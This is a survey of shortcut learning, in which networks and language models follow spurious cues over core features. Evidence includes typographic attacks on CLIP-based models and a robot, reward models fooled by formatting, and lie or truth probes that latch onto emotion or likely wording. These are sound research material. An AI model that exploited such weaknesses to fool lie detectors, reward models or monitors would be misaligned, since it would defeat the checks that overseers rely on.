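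Its demonstration uses points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the crescents were moved slightly apart, so that a straight line could just pass between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual penalties on large weights did not restore the curved boundary, but a penalty on large outputs did. This supports the explanation, because that penalty stops a network from becoming very confident based on one feature.

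### Two skews in the training data

Networks also rely on cues that are no simpler than the core feature and that don't match the label in some training examples. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add the results, and found two causes, which they call geometric and statistical skew.

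Geometric skew arises because a small group of examples contains fewer hard cases. Suppose a classifier sees two numbers, one for the expression and one for the word. Both are positive for "happy" and negative for "sad", and the word is always +1 or −1. Long training tends towards the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Say the faintest smile among thousands of aligned pictures measures 0.2, and the faintest among the few conflict pictures measures 1. A classifier that uses only the expression needs a weight of 5 to lift the faintest smile to a score of 1. With the word's help, it needs only 1.67 for the expression and 0.67 for the word:

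- Faintest aligned smile: 1.67 × 0.2 + 0.67 = 1
- Faintest conflict smile: 1.67 × 1 − 0.67 = 1

Training therefore favours the classifier that uses the word. If a test picture shows a smile of 0.2 and the word SAD, its score is 1.67 × 0.2 − 0.67 = −0.33, and the classifier labels it sad. It makes the same mistake on any smile below 0.4, so if this account is right, errors in a reversed test should be most common among faint smiles.

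Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed on digits and small photographs that separating more examples takes larger weights. They also prove that the cue's weight lies between 1 − 2√k and 1/k − 1, where k is the weight size needed to separate the conflict examples alone, divided by the size needed to separate all examples. In the smile example k is 0.2, so the limits are 0.11 and 4. This range is wide, but its lower limit approaches 1 as the conflict examples become few and easy to separate.

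To isolate the statistical skew, suppose every expression measures exactly +1 or −1. The smallest weights now give the word zero weight, but training takes extremely long to reach them. If the word matches the label in 90% of pictures, a first step of size one gives the expression a weight of 1 and the word a weight of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The conflict pictures then correct this slowly. Under the exponential loss used in the proofs, which behaves much like cross-entropy, the word's contribution to the score settles at ½ ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.10, while the expression's keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of training time. The word's contribution falls to a tenth of the expression's after about 100,000 units of time (steps multiplied by step size), and to a twentieth after about six billion.

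Real data usually have both skews, so the researchers designed an experiment to isolate the statistical one. They made two copies of each image, one with an aligned cue and one with a conflicting cue. They then duplicated the aligned copies until they outnumbered the conflicting copies ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the geometry stays the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced one, for both digits and photographs.

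### A conspicuous cue can beat a reliable one

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how often it points to the right label in training, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. They note that "strength" in the theory of gradient starvation mixes the two. In their experiments, they generated data from two hidden features and made one more available by enlarging it, or made the other less available by passing it through random nonlinear transformations. They also calculated how much the best possible classifier would rely on each feature, and counted only reliance beyond that as *shortcut bias*.

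When the core and spurious features each predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks preferred the larger one. When the size difference was big enough, they preferred the larger feature even if it was less reliable. Making the core feature harder to extract also increased the bias toward the spurious one, as did adding layers to the network.

Linear networks showed little bias. This fits the example with the word and the expression, where enlarging the word's values makes the classifier rely more on the word in the first steps, but the word's contribution still settles at 1.10.

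Hermann and colleagues derive that, in a simple nonlinear network, the feature with the larger product a × μ has more influence, where a is the feature's size and μ is the distance of each class average from the boundary, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The less reliable feature should therefore have more influence once it is 1.24 times as large as the other. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference in influence first appears in the ninth derivative of their measure, so 1.24 is a rough guide at best.

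In images, a feature's size corresponds to the area it covers. A ResNet-18 trained on images with a coloured circle and a coloured square relied on the circle when it was larger, even when the square's colour predicted the label better. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour raised accuracy on conflict images.

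Networks do not seem to find backgrounds easier than birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by also reversing the task, so that the background was the core feature and the bird was the cue. When the cue was completely correlated with the label, worst-group accuracy was similar on the two tasks, at 38.4% for classifying birds and 36.1% for classifying backgrounds.

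Under a complete correlation, both tasks have the same training images and labels, so the trained networks should behave alike. In each conflict cell, the share of answers that match the bird and the share that match the background add up to 100%. The two low scores add up to less, so they must come from different cells. The networks apparently followed the background on about 62% of one kind of conflict image and the bird on about 64% of the other, so neither feature won outright. This may be because any sign of water, in the bird or behind it, pushed the answer towards "water". Kirichenko and colleagues' networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have made birds easier to recognise.

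Availability is also harder to measure in a trained network than to set in synthetic data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of availability rose when the cue became more correlated with the label, so the measure partly reflected predictivity. On Waterbirds, it failed to detect a shortcut that the network learned later than another one.

### What pretraining has already made easy to extract

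BERT could tell subjects from objects, yet in the HANS test it failed every sentence pair in which the two were swapped. To explain such cases, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that a model's use of a feature depends on how easily it can extract that feature, relative to the cue, after pretraining, and on how many training examples contradict the cue.

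They measured *extractability* by description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels for a set of examples to someone who already has the examples and trains a classifier as the labels arrive. The sender needs fewer bits when the feature is easier to learn, because the classifier sooner predicts most of the labels.

For a clean test, they trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers. The cue was the presence of the number 2, which took about 400 bits to describe. The core feature varied:

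| Core feature | Thousands of bits |
|---|---|
| Contains the number 1 | 0.29 |
| Begins with a repeated number | 176 |
| Has two equal neighbours | 242 |
| First number equals the last | 398 |

The researchers then replaced some of the 200,000 training sequences with ones that contained the cue but lacked the core feature. When the core feature was the number 1, replacing 0.1% of the data eliminated errors. When it was a match between the first and last numbers, the network kept following the cue even when a large share of the data contradicted it.

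Lovering and colleagues found the same relationship in 20 sets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, using BERT, GPT-2 and other language models. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models that learn from rewards instead of labels. Both results could still have another cause. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that a model uses a feature because it is more extractable. Testing this would require making a feature more extractable and seeing whether the model then used it more.

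A model does not necessarily use a feature it can extract. The models that Warstadt and colleagues pretrained on less text could detect grammatical features but still followed surface cues.

### The core feature may still be inside

A classifier that ignores the core feature in its answers can still represent it internally. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds with three mix rates and tested them with and without the backgrounds:

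| Training images where background matches bird | Worst group, with backgrounds | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the networks that had never seen a conflict example recognised birds almost perfectly once the background was gone. But they may have learned about birds during pretraining.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues. The upper half was always a digit, and the lower half was another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. When the two halves were completely correlated, the networks followed the upper digit and scored 0% in the worst group. The researchers then trained probes on the networks' activations, using equal numbers of examples from all four cells. The probes identified the lower digit or item of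 clothing with high accuracy but were much less accurate on vehicles.

A control experiment weakens the result for digits and clothing. The researchers trained a network on the upper digits alone, then used a probe to read the lower half from its activations. The probe scored 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. Features learned for one digit task evidently help with similar pictures, so a high probe score does not show that a network learned anything from the lower half.

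The vehicle results are better evidence. When 1% of the training examples were conflict examples, a probe identified cars and trucks almost as accurately as a network trained on vehicles alone, well above 61.4%, so these few examples had taught the network about vehicles. By contrast, *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) found signs that a strong preference for the digit made networks lose some of the random features they started with.

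### A strength score for 37 text features

In August 2026, researchers tested 37 text features against one another in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. Each feature had two values, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and false or accurate. For 663 of the 666 possible pairs of features, all four combinations of values were possible, and a language model generated passages for each combination. The researchers trained on each pair twice, once for each way of matching the values, for a total of 1,326 contests. In one contest, all the code in the training data had Spanish text and all the prose was in English. When the classifier then saw English code and Spanish prose, it classified them by language.

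They ran each contest both with full fine-tuning and with a probe on the model's activations, averaged over the passage. The winning margin was the mean log-odds on the conflict examples. They gave each feature a *strength*, similar to a chess rating, chosen so that the margin between two features was roughly the difference between their strengths. To test these strengths, they left out one pair at a time, calculated the strengths from the remaining pairs and predicted the missing result.

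| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted winners in left-out pairs | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Rank correlation with four other models | 0.82–0.92 | 0.98–0.99 |

The strongest features included language and leetspeak (replacing letters with digits, as in "h3ll0"), both of which affect nearly every word of a passage. Passage length, topic and paragraph layout predicted the winner little or no better than chance. A predictor that used only the words in the passages was right about 67% of the time, partly because features such as language and code have their own vocabulary.

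Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (here, going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest features. A team that trains a lie detector on data where the lies are also more emotional will therefore probably get an emotion detector. In one contest, a fine-tuned classifier labelled a flatly written passage "not emotional" even though every sentence in it was false, including a claim that engines under the Atlantic drive the tides. In a larger, 27-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning strengthened all the safety-related features, harmfulness the most.

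The ranking was much the same when the researchers trained models to behave differently on the two kinds of passage, or trained reward models, which score other models' answers. It was also much the same when they put examples in the prompt instead of training, though the margins were about six times smaller. Fine-tuning and probes agreed less well when there were six features at once instead of two.

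### Why a probe follows the larger activation difference

For probes, simple geometry explains why one number per feature is enough. We can treat a passage's average activation as a point in space and assume that features A and B move it independently. One value of A moves the point from a center **m** by a vector **u**, and the other value moves it by −**u**. The two values of B move it by **v** and −**v**. The full activation difference is therefore 2**u** for A and 2**v** for B.

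1. The training classes are the two aligned cells, with averages **m** + **u** + **v** and **m** − **u** − **v**.
2. A simple probe assigns each passage to the nearer class average, so it scores a passage **x** by (**u** + **v**) · (**x** − **m**). A positive score means the first class.
3. In one conflict cell, A has its first value and B its second, so the average passage is **m** + **u** − **v**.
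4. Its score is (**u** + **v**) · (**u** − **v**) = |**u**|² − |**v**|², because the two mixed terms cancel.

The score is positive when **u** is longer than **v**, so the probe follows the feature that moves the activations further. If the lengths are 3 and 2, the margin is 9 − 4 = 5. In the other conflict cell the margin is −5, and the probe follows A there too. A feature's strength is thus the squared length of its activation difference, up to a constant.

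The result is exact for this simple probe and approximate for the logistic probes in the experiment. Real features also don't combine exactly additively. The 96.5% success rate is therefore mainly evidence that they combine approximately additively in averaged activations.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive a similar rule for the error rate in the worst group. For each feature, they multiply the size of its activation difference by how closely the classifier's weights align with that difference. The error rises as the cue's product increases and falls as the core feature's product increases, reaching 50% when the two products are equal.

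Activation differences predict less well which cues a fine-tuned model will follow. A planted word or random string barely changes the activations averaged over a whole passage, but fine-tuned models often followed such marks. The rank correlation between activation differences and a cue's strength in fine-tuning was 0.63 for the passage average and 0.85 for the last position, just before the model answers. Fine-tuning may teach the model to look for the mark and carry the information to that position, but the researchers could not establish the cause.

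### What changes the winner

**Naming the feature.** Adding an instruction to the prompt, such as to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained, usually moved the fine-tuned classifier towards the named feature. This included most contests that the feature had been losing. For some of the strongest features, though, naming made the classifier follow them less. In the 27-billion-parameter model, naming helped even with lying. Probes hardly changed, because the instruction barely altered the activations for the passage itself.

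When the researchers made the losing feature more extreme, for example by making every sentence a blatant lie, fine-tuned classifiers shifted towards it by an average of 3.7 nats of log-odds (each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7). The shift reversed 58% of near-ties but no decisive results. Probes shifted by 0.22 nats, and the winner changed in only one of the 663 probe contests.

**Adding conflict examples.** For both methods, the number of conflict examples mattered more than their share of the training data. The mix rate alone is therefore not enough to predict the result, because a rate of 1% gives many more conflict examples in a large dataset than in a small one.

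The researchers also trained the classifier on three cells: both aligned cells and one whole conflict cell, labelled by the weaker feature. This moved nearly every pair 10 to 20 nats towards that feature, but the classifier handled the fourth cell correctly in only 69% of cases. It consistently failed when the difference in strength was above about 12.7 nats. These failures mostly involved lying and other safety-related features.

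A classifier trained on three of the four cells can still learn a wrong rule. Suppose the training set has smiling faces marked with the word HAPPY, unsmiling faces marked SAD and smiling faces marked SAD. The rule "happy if there is a smile or the word HAPPY" fits all three cells but wrongly classifies an unsmiling face marked HAPPY as happy.

Reversing the training correlation can change which cue a fine-tuned model follows. A model trained on confident, happy passages and hedged, sad ones classified passages by mood. When the researchers instead paired confidence with sadness and hedging with happiness, the model classified them by confidence. These switches usually, but not always, involved features with related activations, and the researchers found no rule that predicted them. Probes almost never switched cues. The geometry above explains why: training on the other two cells changes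 the probe's direction to **u** − **v**, but the margin in the remaining cells is still |**u**|² − |**v**|².

When two features were about equally strong (a near-tie), about 40% of fine-tuning runs collapsed, meaning the classifier gave almost every passage the same label. In other cases, retraining on the same data changed which feature the classifier followed. The scoring may explain part of the link between near-ties and collapse. A classifier that always gives the same label favours one feature in one conflict cell and the other feature in the other cell, so its average margin is close to zero, as in a near-tie.

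The researchers put the chance that their overall account was right at about 80%, and thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong. A person designed the experiments, but an AI system carried out most of them and sometimes misread its instructions. The researchers spot-checked the code and the passages but did not review them in detail. They worried most about the generated passages. An unnoticed pattern in the passages for one feature would distort all of that feature's contests, and predictions for left-out pairs would not reveal it because the same pattern would also affect that feature's other pairs.

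### Which causes can the experiments tell apart?

Experiments that change one property at a time show that classifiers follow the cue for several reasons. Duplicating images isolates the effect of statistical skew. In separate experiments, Hermann and colleagues varied a feature's size and how deeply it was buried, and both mattered. Shah and colleagues found that networks preferred a noisy feature to features that were always right, so reliability can't be the whole explanation.

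The explanations are much harder to separate with natural features. Leetspeak is easy to describe, easy to extract and present in almost every word, so simplicity, extractability and availability all predict that it will win. Lying is weak by all three standards. A planted word is more useful for comparing the explanations, because the rule for detecting it is very simple but its effect on the average activation is small. Such marks were weak cues for probes on averaged activations but often strong ones for fine-tuned classifiers. The size of a cue's effect on the average activation therefore seems to decide which cue wins for these probes, while fine-tuning can find a simple cue even when that effect is small. These results don't show how much gradient starvation contributes, because the researchers measured the finished classifiers and not the order in which they learned the features.

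Which cue wins also depends on what the classifier is trained to do. *Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026) compared two small networks of nearly equal size on the same synthetic data, in which a cue matched the label 90% of the time. One network learned only to tell the labels apart. The other learned what inputs with each label look like and chose the label that made a new input most probable. The second network did worse in its worst group, plausibly because it had to model the cue whether or not it needed the cue to tell the labels apart. The same pattern appeared in film reviews rewritten in youth slang or mock-Shakespearean English. When 90% of the training reviews were in the style that matched their label, a GPT-2 classifier of the second kind scored close to 0% in its worst group, while a BERT classifier of the first kind scored about 27%. GPT-2 and BERT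 differ in other ways, so the small networks are the better evidence.

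## Do large pretrained models, and classifiers built on them, still follow the wrong cue?

Large pretrained models, including some released in 2026, still often follow the wrong cue, but how often varies greatly between tests. A misleading word next to an object lowered one 2024 model's accuracy by three points, while five leading models from early 2025 answered wrongly nearly every time they were shown an animal with an extra leg. Testers also seldom know what data these models were trained on, a difficulty that most earlier tests avoid.

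### Reversing a cue without knowing the training data

In the smile test, the builder decides how often the word HAPPY appears with a smile, but nobody can look up how often the dogs in a large model's training data have four legs. Testers presume that they nearly always do, and then show the model a dog with five. If the presumption is wrong, the five-legged dog doesn't reverse a correlation in the training data, and a low score must have some other cause.

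Asking a model about unaltered pictures first helps show whether its errors on altered ones come from memory. If it can't name the usual number of stripes on a logo, its errors on an altered logo don't come from remembering that number. Another approach is to collect a model's mistakes and work back to the cues behind them, as *Escaping the SpuriVerse* does. The paper points out that building a lopsided training set, as for Waterbirds, is of little use for studying a model that never trained on it, and that nobody can label every possible cue in web-scale data.

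Neither approach gives a mix rate. A model that answers "four" for a five-legged dog gets the same score whether it trained on thousands of such images or none, although the failure is worse if it trained on thousands. Later models may also have trained on the published test images, which would raise their scores without changing how they treat other cues.

A written question partly makes up for this. A classifier that learns only from labels has to infer which feature they refer to, and when the core and spurious features are completely correlated, either one fits the labels. A question such as "What entity is depicted in the image?" specifies the core feature, so a model that answers with a word written beside the object is clearly wrong.

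### Misleading words in the picture

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. It converts a picture and several candidate descriptions into lists of numbers and picks the description whose list is most similar to the picture's. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) showed that a handwritten label could change CLIP's answer. When the researchers put a label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.7%.

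Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, define this failure as a cue-following rate far above conflict accuracy when a misleading word is added to a picture. They also explain that CLIP, though old, still matters because many larger models that discuss pictures with users, including LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL, use CLIP-type image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers.

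*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of such labels. Nine people photographed everyday objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word on it. The set has 1,162 photographs, covering 660 objects and 206 words. In a second version of every photograph, the researchers painted over the writing in the colour of the note, which gives a core-alone control with the same object, lighting and background. In a third version, they put the word back in a computer font.

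Every model had to choose between the object's name and the written word. Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy was about 26 percentage points lower with the handwritten words than with blank notes, and about 36 points lower with the printed ones. Westerhoff and colleagues also tested a dozen larger models that can answer questions in words. These are some of the results:

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word |
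|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Comparison with the blank notes shows that the handwritten words caused almost all of the errors made beside them, so OpenAI's CLIP followed the word about two thirds of the time. The last two rows describe past models, GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025.

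The 26-point average probably understates the problem for models that can read. Thirteen of the 99 models, all trained on relatively little data, lost almost no accuracy, and several scored slightly higher with the misleading word. Some of the thirteen recognised only about three quarters of the objects even beside a blank note. The thirteen were probably unaffected because they couldn't read the words, which a cue-alone control would have revealed. Without them, the average drop is about 30 points.

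Training data made a large difference. Among models with the same design and amount of training, one trained on unfiltered web pictures scored 88.7% with the handwritten words, while another, trained only on pictures that OpenAI's CLIP rated as good matches for their captions, scored 71.2%. CLIP gives a high match rating to a picture with its own caption printed in it, so the filter may have selected pictures that train a model to rely on text rather than on the objects shown.

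The three LLaVA models in the table all use the OpenAI encoder from the first row. The largest scored 84.9% where that encoder scored 33.9% by itself, so the encoder must still pass on much information about the object. Liu and colleagues found further evidence when they adjusted or switched off the parts of CLIP-type encoders that respond most to lettering. Without retraining, the encoders and several larger models built on them became substantially more accurate on pictures with misleading text. But a more robust encoder doesn't always help. Westerhoff and colleagues built a LLaVA model around an encoder that had lost only 25 points instead of 65, and the new model did no better on their photographs than the original.

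Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, found that misleading text inserted into pictures lowered accuracy mostly through its meaning rather than by cluttering the picture. They tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B, on 600 pictures. Average accuracy was 88.9% without the misleading text and 57.1% with it. Changing the text's appearance but keeping its wording, for example by blurring or rotating it, raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while changing or removing its meaning raised it to 86.6%.

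These are small open models from 2025. A September 2026 test used newer ones, but it sets one text against another instead of a word against an object. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) showed six models 300 images in which each letter of one text, drawn in thin, sharp lines, lies over a letter of another text, drawn in soft shading. People read the sharp text completely in 99.7% of the images and the shaded text in 96.3%. When asked simply to transcribe everything, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 read the sharp text in 80% to 99% of the images and the shaded text in none.

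When the researchers shrank the images until the sharp lines disappeared, the same models read the shaded text in at least 93.7% of them. So the models could read the shaded letters, and the sharp letters seem to have interfered. The researchers didn't test either layer by itself at full size, which would have been a cleaner control.

In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) studied a simulated household robot that fetches objects. A sticker bearing the name of the requested object misled the robot in 40 of 59 trials (67.8%). The robot stored the mistaken name in its map of the room, so the error persisted after the sticker was out of view, and the robot sometimes delivered the wrong object. The 67.8% rate doesn't apply to household robots in general, because the researchers modified the robot so that CLIP could overrule its original object detector, which printed words don't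 affect. They also kept only 59 of 1,199 trials, those where they could attribute any failure to the sticker.

### Familiar things with one detail changed

A model can also answer from memory when there is no misleading text. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one detail of familiar things. They gave birds a third leg, dogs a fifth leg and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and altered flags, chessboards and other game boards. They then asked models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The usual number is the spurious cue, and the number in the picture is the core feature.

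Five models from the first half of 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) made no mistakes in naming the subject or giving the usual answer on 66 unaltered images. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the memorised one. Their accuracy was about 2% on animal legs, 6% on logos, 9% on flags and 26% on chess pieces.

The 17.05% is an average over seven subjects, two of which differ from the rest. In one, the models had to count the marks in an odd cell of a patterned grid. They could not have memorised the answer, so the cue is the pattern of the surrounding cells. The other consists of optical illusions, and its score of 50.9% covers both altered and unaltered drawings. On the altered ones alone, the models scored 23.7%. Using that figure would lower the average to about 13%.

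Removing the background or other surroundings raised accuracy to 38.1% and cut memorised answers to 35.1%, but other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%. Correct answers replaced only about half of the lost memorised answers, so the models evidently had some trouble counting as well. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, depending on the task, which suggests that some of the images are hard for people too.

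In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) used mostly small numbers to try to tell whether a model was remembering the usual number or counting badly. Their 554 image pairs cover 379 subjects and include pictures such as a rabbit with four ears. The two images in a pair differ only in the edited part, and people checked all of them. The 16 models tested included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from 2026.

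Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, built a similar test with objects, logos, counts and brain scans. Their prompts state the usual fact before asking about the picture, so a model has to resist a written cue as well as its own memory. These are the main results of the three tests:

| Test | Model | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | average of five from 2025 | 100% | 17.1% |
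| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5 (2025) | 78.3% | 46.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 70.7% | 46.6% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | average of 16 | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The rows don't measure progress from 2025 to 2026, because each test has its own images and questions. For example, Alzahrani and colleagues' main test is multiple choice with four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. A later model may do better on the older images, or may have seen them in training.

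In the multiple-choice test, the models gave the usual number in 39.1% of their answers on altered images and another wrong number in 11.4%. If the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, the usual number would have made up about 17% of answers, so most of the mistakes came from preferring the usual number. The models gave the usual number for roughly two thirds of the images with a part removed, such as an animal with three legs, but for only 22% to 36% of those with extra parts.

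Replacing "parrot" with "this animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture itself seems to prompt the remembered number. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by a modest 4.3 points, though those parts often reveal which animal it is.

People scored 97.5% on the altered images, 48 points more than the models. But the human answer for each image was a majority vote among 25 people, which hides individual mistakes. Each model answered alone, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in the main test.

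### Starting from a model's own mistakes

Vo et al. and Alzahrani et al. had to guess which facts a model would fall back on. SpuriVerse instead started with 11,225 questions about real pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that might come from a spurious cue, and human reviewers agreed with 194 of them. In one example, a model might say that it is raining because a person is holding an umbrella, although the sun is out.

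For each of these cases, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept a case if any of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse with the cue. This left 124 cases, each with one real picture and ten generated ones that contain the cue.

Fifteen models were tested, the newest from early 2025. On the real pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored highest at 35.0%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On the generated pictures with the cue, o4-mini scored highest at 50.5%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the 15 models scored between 68% and 85%.

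The scores on the real pictures understate the models' accuracy, because the researchers chose pictures that GPT-4o got wrong. GPT-4o scored lowest on them, at 17.3%, but third highest on the generated pictures, at 47.2%. A below-chance score on questions selected this way is weak evidence that a model follows cues.

Comparing generated pictures with and without the cue is more informative, but the selection adds some noise here too. With ten pictures in each condition, a model that is right 60% of the time in both will score at least 30 points lower with the cue about one time in eight. With three models to choose from, some of the 124 patterns probably passed by chance. Testing each pattern on new pictures would show how many.

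The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated pictures for most of the patterns and tested it on real pictures for patterns it had not seen. Its accuracy on these rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Llama 3.2 11B improved from 41.6% to 80.0% on the unseen patterns and lost 17 points on ordinary questions.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* takes this as a sign that models can learn to consider the whole scene, and suggests that they lose accuracy elsewhere because they had been relying on shortcuts. But in the fine-tuning pictures, the cue always suggests the wrong answer. A model could do well by learning to reject the obvious answer, much as the hospital model trained on reversed records learned to predict the opposite of its cue. That would also explain the losses on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

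After fine-tuning on data that included ordinary questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.8% on the unseen patterns and 74.5% on ordinary questions. Both scores are well above the original 35.2%, but only about 25 patterns were left for testing, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Does it help to warn the model?

If a model follows a cue because it has misunderstood the question, a clearer instruction should help. Four of the tests tried this:

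| Test | Added instruction | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAM | do not let the writing fool you | – | about the same |
| CounterCount, average of 16 models | images may be altered, so count only what you see | 49.5% | 53.8% |
| SpuriVerse, GPT-4o | describe possible misleading features, then answer without them | 16.1% | 41.9% |
| SpuriVerse, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | the same | 37.9% | 51.6% |
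| Two overlaid texts, shaded text | ignore the sharp lines and read the shading | 0% | at most 1% |

The instruction in *CounterCount* is hard to misunderstand, and it made no real difference to people, who were already counting what they saw. The models' small gain suggests that misunderstanding the question explains few of their mistakes. In the test with two overlaid texts, the instruction got several models to report a second text, but they usually made most of it up.

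The SpuriVerse gains are larger, perhaps because its instruction makes the model list the suspicious features before it answers. GPT-4o's gain of 26 points is inflated, since the questions were chosen because it had answered them wrongly, and almost any change of prompt would correct some of those answers. On the generated pictures, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each gained 15 points. Neither model's score on ordinary questions changed by more than two points.

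Longer reasoning also helped a little. When Alzahrani and colleagues switched it on for four open models, average accuracy on altered images rose by 3.8 points. They didn't try this with GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5, so those models' scores may understate what they can do in normal use. In Vo and colleagues' data, accuracy rose with reasoning length and then fell. Models may reason longest about the questions that are hardest for them, so the fall doesn't prove that too much reasoning does harm.

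Helping models look more closely at an image has had mixed results. Sun and colleagues added outlines, crops and enlarged views of the important part of the picture. Crops and enlargements helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had little effect on several open models or made them worse. When Vo and colleagues let o4-mini use image tools, it used them on only 30% of questions, and its score rose by two points.

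### Reward models and the style of an answer

Developers train chatbots using reward models, which learn to score responses by training on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. If the better answers also tend to be longer and more neatly formatted, length and formatting become spurious cues.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reverses them. It pairs a correct answer with one that contains a subtle error, and has each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings, lists and other formatting. This gives nine comparisons per question. In three of them the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in three the styles match, and in three the correct answer is the plainer one. The best of nearly 40 reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, preferred the correct answer this often:

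| Correct answer's style | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| More elaborate | 89.0% |
| The same | 74.7% |
| Plainer | 46.6% |

The middle row is a control that tests whether the reward model can detect the error at all. It did so about three times in four, so its below-chance score in the last row must be due largely to style. Training a chatbot with this reward model would often reward wrong answers for being nicely laid out.

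This result is from 2024, and reward models have improved a lot since. In July 2025, Skywork reported that the best of its second-generation models averaged about 96% over the same three conditions. That model must have scored at least 88% when the correct answer was plainer, even if it got every comparison right in the other two conditions.

### Probes for truth and deception

A probe that reads a language model's activations can have the same problem. In a list of simple facts, the true statements usually have likely wording. For example, "The city of Paris is in France" is true, and most people would expect the last word to be "France". A probe trained on such sentences might detect expected wording instead of truth.

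In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used negation to separate whether a statement is true from how likely its wording is. "The city of Paris is not in France" still ends with the expected word, but it is false. They also trained probes to detect only how likely a text's ending was, using texts that were neither true nor false. These likelihood probes did better than chance at telling true from false in ordinary statements about cities. They generally did badly on negated statements and on comparisons between numbers, where the likelier statements tend to be false or likelihood has little to do with truth. Probes trained on true and false statements did better, so the models' activations contain information about truth beyond how likely the wording is.

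Training a probe on statements and their negations made it work better on other topics. The negated statements act as conflict examples because, with them in the training data, likely wording no longer predicts the label.

Some methods that look for truth without labels can follow cues that don't even correlate with the right answer. One of these, contrast-consistent search, makes two versions of a film review, one stating that the review is positive and the other that it is negative. It then trains a probe to give the two versions confident and opposite answers, assuming that exactly one of them is true.

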